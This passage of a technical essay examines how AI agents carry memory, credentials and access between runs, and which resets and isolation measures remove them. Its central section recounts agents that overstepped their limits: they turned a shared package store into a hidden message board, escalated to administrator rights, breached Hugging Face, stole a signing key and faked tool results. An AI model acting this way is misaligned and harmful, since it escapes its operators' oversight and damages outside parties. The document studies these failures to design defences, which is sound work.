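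Asking the agent to fix its own memory may not work either. Mao and colleagues had a user ask the MiniMax-M3 model, over two turns, to correct or delete a saved claim. About three quarters of the claims remained in the notes, although downstream failure fell from 35.3% to 29.9% on Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% on OpenClaw. Some of the remaining notes may have included a correction. A correction can be enough for a bad opinion, but a key in a corrected note still works until somebody revokes it.

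### A pilot test of memory systems

Ding and colleagues also propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which tests whether a memory system keeps track of deletions and permission changes. It sends the system a series of events, such as a restart, a deletion request or a revoked permission, then asks neutral questions about the current state. A program scores the answers by fixed rules and counts the duties a system must perform separately from the leaks it must avoid, because a system that stores nothing can't leak and would otherwise score well.

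Their pilot used nine sequences of events and, for the memory systems, a small model with seven billion parameters.

| System | Duties performed, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three stores that keep the full text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0 that extracts short facts | 4 | 38 |
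| Mem0 itself, run locally | 3 | 36 |

The three full-text stores scored the same, although one loaded recent events, one loaded everything and one used similarity search. They usually detected deletions, but failed to report which permissions were current after a revocation or to block a task that relied on an old permission. Extracting short facts produced worse results because it removed details such as the link between a value and its deletion. In the local Mem0 setup, a later search returned a deleted billing address.

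Ding and colleagues also recorded real operations in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated payment, music and file apps. The reference program performed all seven duties there, while the other systems performed three to six.

These results support only the narrow conclusion that storing text about permissions is not the same as keeping track of them. Several duties require records that the text stores never kept, so the test's design made some failures likely. The other models tested had between three and eight billion parameters, and a much larger one might work out the current permissions from the full text. Ding and colleagues haven't tested whether adding the missing records to a fact-extracting store would close the gap, and they say the pilot is not a verdict on Mem0.

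### What each safeguard costs

The four common safeguards address different problems, and none of them would reliably stop Tuesday's run from using Monday's server.

| Safeguard | Effect on Tuesday's run | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Notes expire after 14 days | None yet, because the note is a day old | Notes that a monthly job needs |
| Each task has its own memory | None, because both runs do the same task | Preferences and lessons from other tasks |
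| Notes carry source labels | The run stops only if using the server requires approval and the label shows there was none | Very little, in the one complete test |
| Memory contains no secrets | None, because the harness supplies the login key | The ability to log in again by itself to accounts it has opened |

Expiry works best for facts with a predictable lifetime, such as the address of a server that somebody will delete on Friday. Restarting the clock whenever an agent uses a note preserves useful notes, but the nightly-report agent would then keep the server's address forever because it uses the address every night. Counting from the date the note was written avoids this, but the agent then has to relearn things that are still true.

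Separate memories for each task would help most with notes from one task that affect another, such as the saved claims that influenced answers in a different domain. However, the user would have to give the same preferences to both the report agent and the travel agent. A small shared store for harmless preferences would reduce this repetition, provided that agents can't write addresses or procedures to it.

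Source labels have the best measured balance of safety and usefulness, but they affect only how an agent uses a note. They don't remove a key stored in the note, and they don't restrict the agent if the user did give the instruction. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini still took unauthorized actions in 13.4% of cases with correct labels and sources, compared with at most 1.7% for the other six models. A program that checks the label before allowing the action would give an operator firmer protection.

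Telling an agent not to save secrets is probably not enough. When Mao and colleagues gave MiniMax-M3 a strong instruction against saving the user's claim, the saving rate on Hermes-Agent fell only from 22.8% to 14.2%. A filter outside the model can block text that looks like a key, though it will miss some passwords and block some harmless text. With a credential broker, the agent has no keys to write down except the passwords of accounts it opened itself. Unless the agent can hand those passwords to the broker, a person has to log in the next time.

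## Shared infrastructure and the OpenAI agents of 2026

One run of an agent can leave something for another by writing to a service that both can reach, even if the operator switches off the agent's memory, starts every run in a new container and deletes the container afterwards. Package stores and caches are common examples of such shared infrastructure. In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a package store as a message board, and agents in a later test used material left in the store to regain administrator access.

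### How a shared service becomes a channel

Sandboxes without internet access still need software, so many operators run a package store on their own network. The sandboxes download packages from this store instead of a public registry. If the nightly-report agent can also save files there, it can pass on the address of Monday's server without any memory system:

1. On Monday the agent saves a file containing the address to the store.
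2. The harness deletes Monday's container. The file remains, because the store runs on a different machine.
3. On Tuesday the harness starts a clean container and connects it to the same store.
4. Tuesday's agent lists the store's files, opens the one from Monday and reads the address.

The containers are isolated from each other and the reset works as designed, but the store is external state.

An agent may be able to leave a trace for other runs without permission to save files. Many package stores act as caches. When a sandbox requests a package that the store doesn't have, the store downloads it from the public registry and keeps a copy, which other runs may be able to see. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents noticed each other by seeing what other sandboxes had fetched, even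 before any agent in that test had deliberately left a message.

### Search queries that became web pages

Requests can leave traces on the public web too. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's 2026 account of running BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the web. Some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page from a visitor's search, and search engines can index these pages. Over repeated runs of the benchmark, the agents' queries accumulated as web pages. One later agent correctly concluded that other agents had already searched for the same puzzle.

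The pages can show how an earlier agent broke down the question or which answer it was considering, though they may not contain answers. The post compares them to the scent trails ants leave for each other. It also suggests that agents given the same question will make similar searches and therefore find each other's pages. This is plausible, but the post has no data on whether agents that found the pages searched differently. One commenter asks what an agent could do with the knowledge that somebody had searched before.

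No agent gained access to anything in this case, so it is evidence only of a channel for information. The channel required no shared login or writable folder, and no agent had to intend it. Cleanup is difficult because Anthropic can't delete pages from other companies' websites. According to the post, Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses was not enough. The post suggests finding out in advance which sites create such pages, or sending searches through an environment that doesn't write to the public web. An environment that only replays saved pages would work, but agents could then search only those pages.

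### From a stray file to an administrator account

OpenAI trains and tests models in containers that it creates separately for each run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these containers got their software from an internal installation of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. By design, many runs used the same Artifactory credential.

In the report's timeline, an agent wrote the first known file there on April 20, 2026. The main account starts on May 8, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. On May 12, an agent in a similar position needed a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and wrote a note asking for it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes,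 and over time they added their own. The shared credential allowed them to write without breaking into anything.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, relying partly on information from the message board. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On June 26, agents exploited another flaw to get administrator rights while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. One agent then created a persistent account, though the report's timeline lists two, created nine minutes apart, where its text mentions only one. Agents also installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring alert on June 27 led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

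Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. The next day, responders found the account and the plugins, took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, OpenAI had started a rebuilt server, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

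### The second board and the recovered key

On July 8, agents were using a new message board. They wrote messages in the names of folders in Artifactory's cache, instead of in files as they had before. Wijk and colleagues found that this required only the permissions needed to install packages.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could read them. Over the next three days, agents used leaked credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials, some of which they posted on the board. On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's Artifactory used to sign access tokens.

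Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation run, running on a different internal model, searched the Artifactory cache. In parts that required no login, they found signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for creating tokens, all left by earlier activity linked to the incident. They created a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Agents also got into OpenAI's cloud systems that day and read 956 stored secrets. An alert at 12:03 UTC started the investigation, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created,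 disabled 311 repositories used for messages and ended six pods (groups of containers that run together).

### What the outside researchers could establish

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the period from July 7 to 13. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

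Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, and most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI supplied the data, which included 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. Agents had faked some tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. Three people couldn't read that much text, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their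 conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The participation figures are better supported than the findings about motives. The researchers tried to trace each message in a random sample of 100 to the run that sent it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of those agents' transcripts are missing. The findings about motives come mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of other agents' reasoning. The investigation did not cover the events in May and on July 19, so OpenAI's own report is the only detailed account of them.

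### Sharing and inheritance

Most of the activity between July 8 and 13 was sharing among runs that were active at the same time. A run inherits something only if the run that left it has already ended. Resetting a service between runs can prevent inheritance, but it does not stop two agents from using the service at the same time.

Some cases fall between sharing and persistence. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent asked the agent that had started it for its notes. Both had the same task, but the new agent had a much larger budget left. The older agent posted its notes as a file so that the new one could take over its research. The older agent was still running that afternoon, so this was sharing, but a chain of such handovers can carry information far beyond the end of any one run.

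Overlapping runs also leave an operator little time to reset the service. With 200 runs a day lasting an hour each, about eight are active at any moment. If they start at random times, there are only about 20 seconds a day when none is active.

Information on the board also survived resets within a run. OpenAI's system occasionally returned a container and the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages on the board remained. Agents seem to have started backing up their notes there for this reason.

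Some agents even left information they could never use themselves. They set up scripts to report on the scoring program after they submitted their answers, when their own runs would be over. One of these scripts sent the board the beginning of the command that started the scorer. In their reasoning, agents described such work as helping their peers. This behavior is closer to Carlsmith's beyond-episode goal than forgetting to log out is, though a few lines of reasoning are weak evidence of a lasting goal.

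Agents that were already running could use the credentials posted on July 10 immediately, and the credentials were still on the board when later evaluations began.

The July 19 incident is the clearest case of inheritance, and it meets all four conditions for carry-over. The key material was still in the cache, the new run could open it without a login, its agents found it, and Artifactory still accepted tokens signed with the key. The agents could use the key to regain access, so no program had to keep running on the server for those six days. They also ran on a different model from the one that drove the July attack, so carry-over didn't require the same weights. OpenAI doesn't say when the run that stored the material ended, but it describes the later run as separate and the material as left over from earlier activity.

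Wijk and colleagues mention another likely case. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method the first group developed for proving who had sent a message. The researchers didn't pursue this case because it happened outside the period they were examining.

### What each clean-up removed and missed

| Clean-up | What it removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 5–6 | The old server's accounts, plugins and messages; the shared credential; the known route to administrator rights | One store for many runs, with other ways to write to it |
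| Hugging Face, by July 13 | The agents' access to its systems | The signing key and stored files in OpenAI's Artifactory |
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Agent-created accounts, repositories and pods, then all access to Artifactory from research containers | Copies held by other companies |

OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the rebuilt server started with an empty cache, so the messages from May and June were gone. But the clean-up left the channel open. On July 6, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new server and failed, but they succeeded on July 8.

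The rebuild also couldn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI says the internal model trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet route were available. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, which probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the test. This learned habit is not carry-over, but it helps explain why a new board appeared on an empty server within two days of cyber tests resuming.

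The figures from July 20 measure the clean-up, not how much access remained. Even with 22 administrator accounts removed, an agent with the signing key could make itself an administrator again. OpenAI's list of measures doesn't mention replacing this key. OpenAI did block research containers from reaching Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment altogether. Cutting off Artifactory was more thorough than removing accounts because it worked even on leftovers that nobody had found.

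Lists of known leftovers can easily be incomplete. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family by July 23, then found another version still in use on July 29.

The agents had also used a leaked login to store credentials and tools in somebody else's account at another company. OpenAI preserved these files before removing them, and they included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, which helped establish that both companies were investigating the same attack. If responders had deleted the files without preserving them, they would have lost that evidence. Other copies, such as the objects that HiddenLayer recovered from public repositories, are harder to remove.

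### Reduced safeguards and impossible tasks

A reasonable objection is that these tests were unusual. OpenAI had switched off its filters against misuse, most of the agents ran on a research model it didn't intend to release, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning.

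OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. When the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products, the rate could fall by more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives neither the rates nor the number of runs. It names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents in July, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording contributed.

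The drop, even if accurate, is in the agents' tendency to use the channel. Artifactory would store a file the same way whatever the agent's instructions. Suppose 1% of 200 daily runs leave an administrator credential in a shared store and each credential lasts a year. The number of valid credentials then settles at 730. If the tendency falls 100-fold, it settles at about seven. Runs inclined to misuse a credential would also become rarer, for example falling from two a day to one every 50 days. That is a large improvement, but such a run could still find several working credentials. If every run had its own store, it would find no credentials left there by other runs, even at the original rate.

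The measurement also leaves out the simplest use of the channel, which is writing notes without compromising anything. Agents did this in May during tasks that involved a spreadsheet and a protein file, not a hacking test. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the spreadsheet task impossible, but the agent had no access to the documents it needed, which can happen in ordinary work too. The July attack is poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would break into another company, but the case for closing the channel doesn't depend on that rate.

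### Read-only mirrors, separate copies and per-run credentials

Operators can restrict what each run writes to a shared service, give each run its own copy of the service, or give each run its own credential.

A read-only mirror is a fixed collection of packages. A program that agents can't reach selects and downloads the packages, and sandboxes can read them but not add to them. If a sandbox requests a package that isn't in the collection, the mirror returns an error. An ordinary cache would fetch the missing package and store it, so it isn't read-only even if agents can't upload files to it. The mirror should also keep its request logs where agents can't see them.

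Permission settings alone are a weak way to enforce this. The June route to administrator rights began with a shared credential meant for reading packages. It is safer to put the files on storage that the server can't change. The disadvantage of a mirror is that an agent can't install a package that nobody selected, which could create more of the impossible tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for other routes.

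If each run gets its own copy of the package store, the harness creates that copy from a fixed image and deletes it along with the container. An agent that becomes administrator controls only its own copy. If the store holds 100 gigabytes, making 200 full copies a day requires writing 20 terabytes. To reduce this, the copies can share one read-only base, with each run's changes saved separately. If a run changes half a gigabyte on average, the 200 runs write 100 gigabytes of temporary data a day.

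Each copy also needs its own signing key. If the copies share a key, anyone who steals it from Monday's copy can create tokens that Tuesday's copy accepts. The separation also fails if an agent can escape its container and reach the machine that hosts the other copies. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents independently took control of the virtual machines running their containers.

A per-run credential opens only one run's folder and stops working when the run ends. The operator can also use it to tell which run wrote a file, which isn't possible with a shared credential. A per-run credential doesn't restrict what agents can read without logging in, so the operator also has to turn off anonymous access. On July 9, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential, agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

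| Measure | Notes of May 12 | Board of July 8 | Key material of July 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mirror | Blocks them | Blocks it if agents can't create folders or leave visible requests | Blocks it unless agents take over the mirror |
| Separate copy per run | Blocks them | Blocks it | Blocks it if each copy has its own signing key |
| Per-run credential | Blocks them if each run sees only its own folder | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself |

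These judgments are based on the designs, because nobody has rerun the incident with the measures in place. They also cover only the package store, but agents with internet access can leave messages elsewhere.

OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that research containers can still reach. Under its new rules, high-risk runs can use only a cached internet-access service. That service could become another shared channel if one run's requests are visible from another, and OpenAI doesn't say whether each run gets its own cache. An operator can test for this by having one run request a page with a made-up name, then looking for any sign of that name from a second run.

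## What episode resets and disposable sandboxes remove

Operators use the word "reset" for actions that restore different things. Clearing a conversation removes text from the model's context, while destroying a virtual machine can remove everything an agent did on one computer. Neither changes anything on another company's servers. The next run can still inherit access or resources if the earlier run left them somewhere the reset doesn't reach, or if the new environment is less clean than the operator thinks.

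### What four common resets restore

When a harness clears the conversation, the model restarts with its original instructions and no history. A password it read earlier is no longer in its context, but the password still works, and any file containing it is still on disk. Saved notes usually remain too, as they did by design in the sycophancy benchmark.

Deleting a container removes more. Docker, a widely used container system, records each container's changes to its image in a separate writable layer. Docker's *Volumes* documentation page explains that this layer disappears with the container. The container's processes also stop. The machine underneath keeps running, and any changes the agent managed to make there remain.

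A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk. Destroying it removes the operating system and every container on it, which matters if an agent escapes its container, as two OpenAI agents did in July 2026. The operator also has to delete the machine's disks, since some cloud disks remain after their servers are deleted.

Reverting a machine to a snapshot returns it to its state when the snapshot was saved. This removes later changes and restores any earlier ones that had since been undone. Some snapshots cover memory as well as the disk, so they also bring back the programs that were running at the time and any keys those programs had loaded.

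### Isolation during a run and erasure after it

Isolation limits what a run can reach while it works, and erasure removes what it leaves afterwards. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. Amazon Web Services (AWS) Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, isolates well but doesn't erase after each request. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, one Lambda environment can't read another's temporary files. But data may remain within an environment for hours, because Lambda uses the same environment for many requests.

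According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, Lambda freezes the environment after a request and can thaw it for a later request to the same function. Temporary files and open database connections remain, and unfinished background processes resume. Lambda typically sets up a new environment for fewer than 1% of requests, but it terminates every environment after a few hours, even a busy one.

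AWS documents this reuse as a way to save time and tells customers to make sure background work finishes before their code exits. If an operator runs agents this way and treats each request as a new sandbox, reuse becomes a way for access and resources to pass from one run to the next. At 200 runs a day, a new run starts about every seven minutes, which could easily be soon enough to get the previous run's environment.

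When a customer's code crashes or times out, AWS Lambda performs what AWS calls a reset, which restarts the software that runs the code but leaves files in the temporary directory. AWS also offers MicroVMs, isolated machines for jobs such as running AI-generated code. Customers can suspend, resume or terminate these machines, or have them suspended automatically when idle. AWS preserves a suspended machine's memory and disk, so a sandbox that appears to have stopped may still contain everything from its last run.

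The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, covers machines that run automated jobs for public code repositories. It recommends destroying the environment after every job to prevent persistence. It also advises against storing sensitive data on these machines, which helps even if someone forgets to destroy the environment.

### Mounted folders and contaminated snapshots

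Containers often need files that outlast them, so Docker provides volumes, which are storage areas outside a container's writable layer. Several containers can use a volume at once, and deleting the containers leaves the volume in place until somebody removes it separately. Docker Compose, a tool for starting groups of containers, creates a volume the first time and reuses it on later starts. An operator can therefore replace the nightly-report agent's container every day, and each new container will open the same folder.

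A harness may also mount a folder from the user's computer so that the agent can edit a project there. The user wouldn't want a reset to remove those edits. The risk is that the agent can also write other things to the folder, such as a key or a script that runs when someone opens the project. Docker can mount a volume as read-only for some containers, or keep temporary files in memory instead of on disk. It can also mount a different subfolder for each container, which stops one run from reading another's files but doesn't delete them.

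A snapshot taken after an agent has run can preserve access the agent gained during that run. Suppose the nightly-report agent installs software during Monday's run, and the operator saves a snapshot afterwards so that later runs can skip the installation. If the agent also saved a database key to disk, every revert restores the key, so deleting the file on Wednesday removes it only until Thursday's revert.

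AWS avoids this with SnapStart, a Lambda feature that starts new environments from a saved copy of memory and disk. Lambda makes the copy when the customer publishes a version of the function, before that version has handled any requests, so the copy contains no data from them. But if the customer's own startup code loads a key before the copy is made, every new environment will contain that key.

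Building each image from a written list of packages is safer than saving a machine that an agent has used. However, if the build downloads those packages from a store that agents can write to, an agent in one run may still be able to alter the image that later runs start from.

### The argument for resets, premise by premise

We can write the case for relying on resets as an argument with four premises:

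1. Everything the run gained is inside what the operator replaces.
2. The replacement contains nothing from earlier runs.
3. No outside system still accepts anything the run gained.
4. The next run can't reach any leftovers.

If these premises are all true, the next run starts with no inherited access. The argument is valid, but it doesn't need all of them at once. If the operator replaces everything with something clean, nothing is left for an outside system to accept or for the next run to reach. The premises about outside systems and reachability are useful as fallbacks if the operator misses something. For each item, it is enough that the operator erases it, the outside system refuses it, or the next run can't reach it.

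That is still hard to achieve, because it has to be true of every item. Suppose a run gains 20 items and the operator's measures deal with each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. About 18% of runs will then leave something usable. At 200 runs a day, that is about 36 runs.

If an agent can only run code on a machine with no network connection, mounted folders or credentials, it is realistic to assume that everything it gains is inside the sandbox. The assumption fails once a tool can change something outside the sandbox, for example by opening an account or sending a message. It can fail even if the agent is restricted to downloads, because a download can leave a copy in a shared cache.

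The easiest premise to check is that the replacement is clean, because the operator has the files. The operator can compute the replacement image's checksum, a short number that changes if any file changes, and compare it with the checksum of an image built before any agent ran. A match confirms that the image is unchanged since then. The operator must also check what the harness adds when the container starts, such as mounted folders and saved notes, because these are not part of the image.

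The operator can ask a provider whether a known credential still works, but it can't ask about an account it doesn't know exists. GitGuardian found that leaked secrets often keep working for years, so the operator can't safely assume that outside systems will reject old credentials unless someone revokes them. But revocation can make up for a failure elsewhere. In the snapshot example, revoking the database key makes it useless even though the file returns with every revert.

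Operators can't easily limit what a new run can reach, because successive runs usually do the same job. If Monday's run needed internet access to register an account, Tuesday's run probably has the same access and can log in to it. An operator could block the site for Tuesday, but only if it knew which site to block. It also can't count on the new run not knowing what an earlier run left behind, as the July 19 incident at OpenAI showed.

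### A phone that returns to the home screen

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, describe a system that trains agents to operate Android apps on many cloud-hosted phones at once. Restoring a phone's system image takes several minutes, which is too slow to do after every episode, so the ordinary clean-up only returns the phone to its home screen. Changes to the file system or the clipboard can persist into the next episode.

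Restoring the phone wouldn't undo everything the agents do, because they use apps connected to outside services. Beechey and colleagues point out that resetting the phone doesn't undo a social-media post, and they call a perfectly clean state unrealistic. They argue that leftover files and irreversible changes are useful in training because an agent has to cope with them in the real world.

The phones are fully restored from time to time through the cloud provider, because accumulated changes could otherwise make some tasks trivial. A task to create a file, for instance, is already done if the file from an earlier episode is still there.

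Suppose an episode and a full reset take five minutes each. Resetting after every episode uses half the phone's time, while resetting after every 20 uses about 5%. But an episode then starts, on average, with changes from 9.5 earlier ones still on the phone, and the last one before a reset starts with changes from 19.

The system can also make the agent clean up after itself. A task can have a setup phase, an execution phase and a teardown phase, in which the agent restores a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. The agent must finish each phase before starting the next, and it moves on to a new task if it runs out of steps, so an agent that gets stuck during execution may never start the teardown. Teardown also relies on the agent remembering what it changed.

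The social media post matters little, but an account or an open login on the same service would survive in the same way. The approach is reasonable for an agent learning to use apps on test accounts, but it would be a poor choice for phones on which agents can reach valuable accounts, unless the operator also ends the logins after every episode.

### When waiting is enough

A partial reset is arguably enough if whatever it leaves behind expires before the next run starts, since nobody then has to find the leftovers or contact the provider. A credential, for example, can't carry over if the time it has left when a run ends is shorter than the gap before the next run.

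This works well for an agent that runs once a night and leaves only a one-hour token, but badly for frequent runs. If 200 runs a day start at random times, the chance that none starts during a credential's remaining lifetime is e^(−200R), where R is that lifetime in days. It is about 12% if 15 minutes remain and about one in 4,000 if an hour remains. Runs that overlap have no gap between them.

The operator can leave a gap between runs. If each run takes an hour and each gap lasts an hour, 12 runs a day can use the same set of services. Other agents that can reach those services also have to wait, because any of them could obtain the token.

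Waiting also doesn't remove accounts, nightly jobs and other things with no expiry date, including any that a run created with short-lived access. The reply is therefore sound only if the operator can ensure that everything a run leaves behind has a known, short lifetime.

### What each reset does to each channel

The table applies to setups where the harness and its memory store run outside the sandbox, as they commonly do, and where a snapshot covers one machine.

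| Channel | Clear the conversation | Delete the container | Destroy the virtual machine | Revert to a snapshot | Revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and accounts | No. Only the copy in the context goes | Partly. Copies inside go, but the service accepts any others | Partly. Copies on the machine go, but accounts stay open | Partly. Newer copies go and older ones return | Yes for credentials. Somebody still has to close the accounts |
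| Permissions | No. The rule is in another system | No. The service or harness still has the rule | Partly. Only rules stored on that machine go | Partly. It undoes only recent changes on that machine | Yes, if it removes the rule as well as the key |
| Files and processes | No. The machine keeps running | Yes, except for files in mounted folders | Yes, if the operator deletes its disks | Yes for anything newer than the snapshot | No. They don't need a valid key to stay in place |
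| Cloud resources | No. The provider runs them | No. They are on other machines | Partly. Only this one machine goes | No. Other machines are unaffected | No. It blocks new requests, but existing servers keep running |
| Memory | No. The notes are in a separate store | No. The store is outside the container | No, unless the store is on that machine | No, unless the snapshot includes the store | No. The note stays, though a key in it stops working |
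| Shared services | No. The service keeps its own files | No. The service runs elsewhere | No, unless the machine hosts the service | No, unless it is a snapshot of the service | Partly. It can block access but doesn't remove the contents |

Disposable sandboxes work best for clearing files and processes, which revoking access doesn't remove. They mostly can't affect credentials and permissions, so the operator has to revoke those separately. An operator who destroys the virtual machine and revokes every credential still has to remove other cloud resources, delete notes and clean up shared services.

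Whether a reset removes some kinds of state depends on where they are stored. If an agent keeps its notes in a text file inside its own container, deleting the container removes them. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, deleting the sandbox also removes the harness's "always allow" rules. Moving more state into the sandbox makes a reset more complete, but users then lose preferences and approvals they may have wanted to keep.

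### A sealed room that removes the incentive

Resets are also meant to change an agent's incentives. If nothing carries over and only the current episode counts, an agent would seem to have no use for lasting access. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator.

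BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends first, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. The argument is as follows:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase the reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the world outside until the door opens, which happens after the episode has ended.
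3. By then, the rewards for the episode are final.
4. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase the reward that BoMAI is trying to maximize.

The room blocks information during an episode, but it doesn't erase anything between episodes. The operator can leave, act on what BoMAI wrote and come back, so one episode can change the outside world in ways that affect the next. BoMAI also keeps a full record of its earlier episodes and learns from it. The design leaves these channels between episodes open and relies for safety on BoMAI having no reason to use them.

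Cohen and colleagues found a gap in the simple argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards are determined, and it might infer that the reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something that would alter that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI has no past experience that would show this inference is wrong.

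BoMAI solves this by favoring explanations of the world that need little memory to predict what happens within an episode. An explanation that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, an explanation that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The proof assumes that any accurate explanation in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true one.

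Given that assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless explanations approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about BoMAI's behavior before that point. The evidence for the memory assumption is also slight. In ten standard test environments, agents for larger environments tended to use bigger networks, but Cohen and colleagues don't claim that this is conclusive.

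The proposed design for the room puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises without authorization, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Its designers think a large company could afford it.

An agent with a web browser is in a very different situation, because it can change the outside world during the episode and those changes can affect its reward before the episode ends. For example, an agent that has to finish a programming task may gain from an extra server within minutes. BoMAI is also impossible to run in practice because it would have to simulate the whole world. The paper supports a conditional claim about incentives, but gives no reason to think that an ordinary sandbox, with its network connection, meets the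 condition.

### Short-sighted learners that act for later steps

The sealed-room argument requires an agent that cares only about the current episode. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted behavior. In their main test of this, each time step counts as an episode. The learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its choice determines its starting state for the next step.

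| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time, even though cooperating would earn more in the long run. Krueger and colleagues call the long-run incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist.

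With a basic learning method, the learners did not act on the incentive. They often did under population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had been cooperating started from a better state, scored higher and got copied. Nobody had changed the reward or told any learner to plan ahead. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

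A different method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without copying between learners. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly cooperated when already in the good state and wrongly credited some of the reward to cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of a cooperative choice. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic method, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping didn't work in a more complex simulation of news recommendations, in which population-based training changed users' interests faster.

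Context swapping would be a weak remedy for inherited access even if it worked every time, because it removes the reward for leaving access behind but not the access itself. If an operator rotates agents among ten machines, a key left on one of them still works for the next agent. The method also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, which would be false if all ten machines could write to the same package store.

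These experiments show that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in today's agents, because the learner had a single adjustable number and the experiment was designed to include the channel. The result depends on that channel. If the environment returned to the same state before every step, cooperating would lose half a point and gain nothing, so the learner would have no incentive to cooperate. Besides removing what an agent leaves behind, complete resets during training can therefore prevent it from learning to leave things for later.

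### Testing a reset with markers

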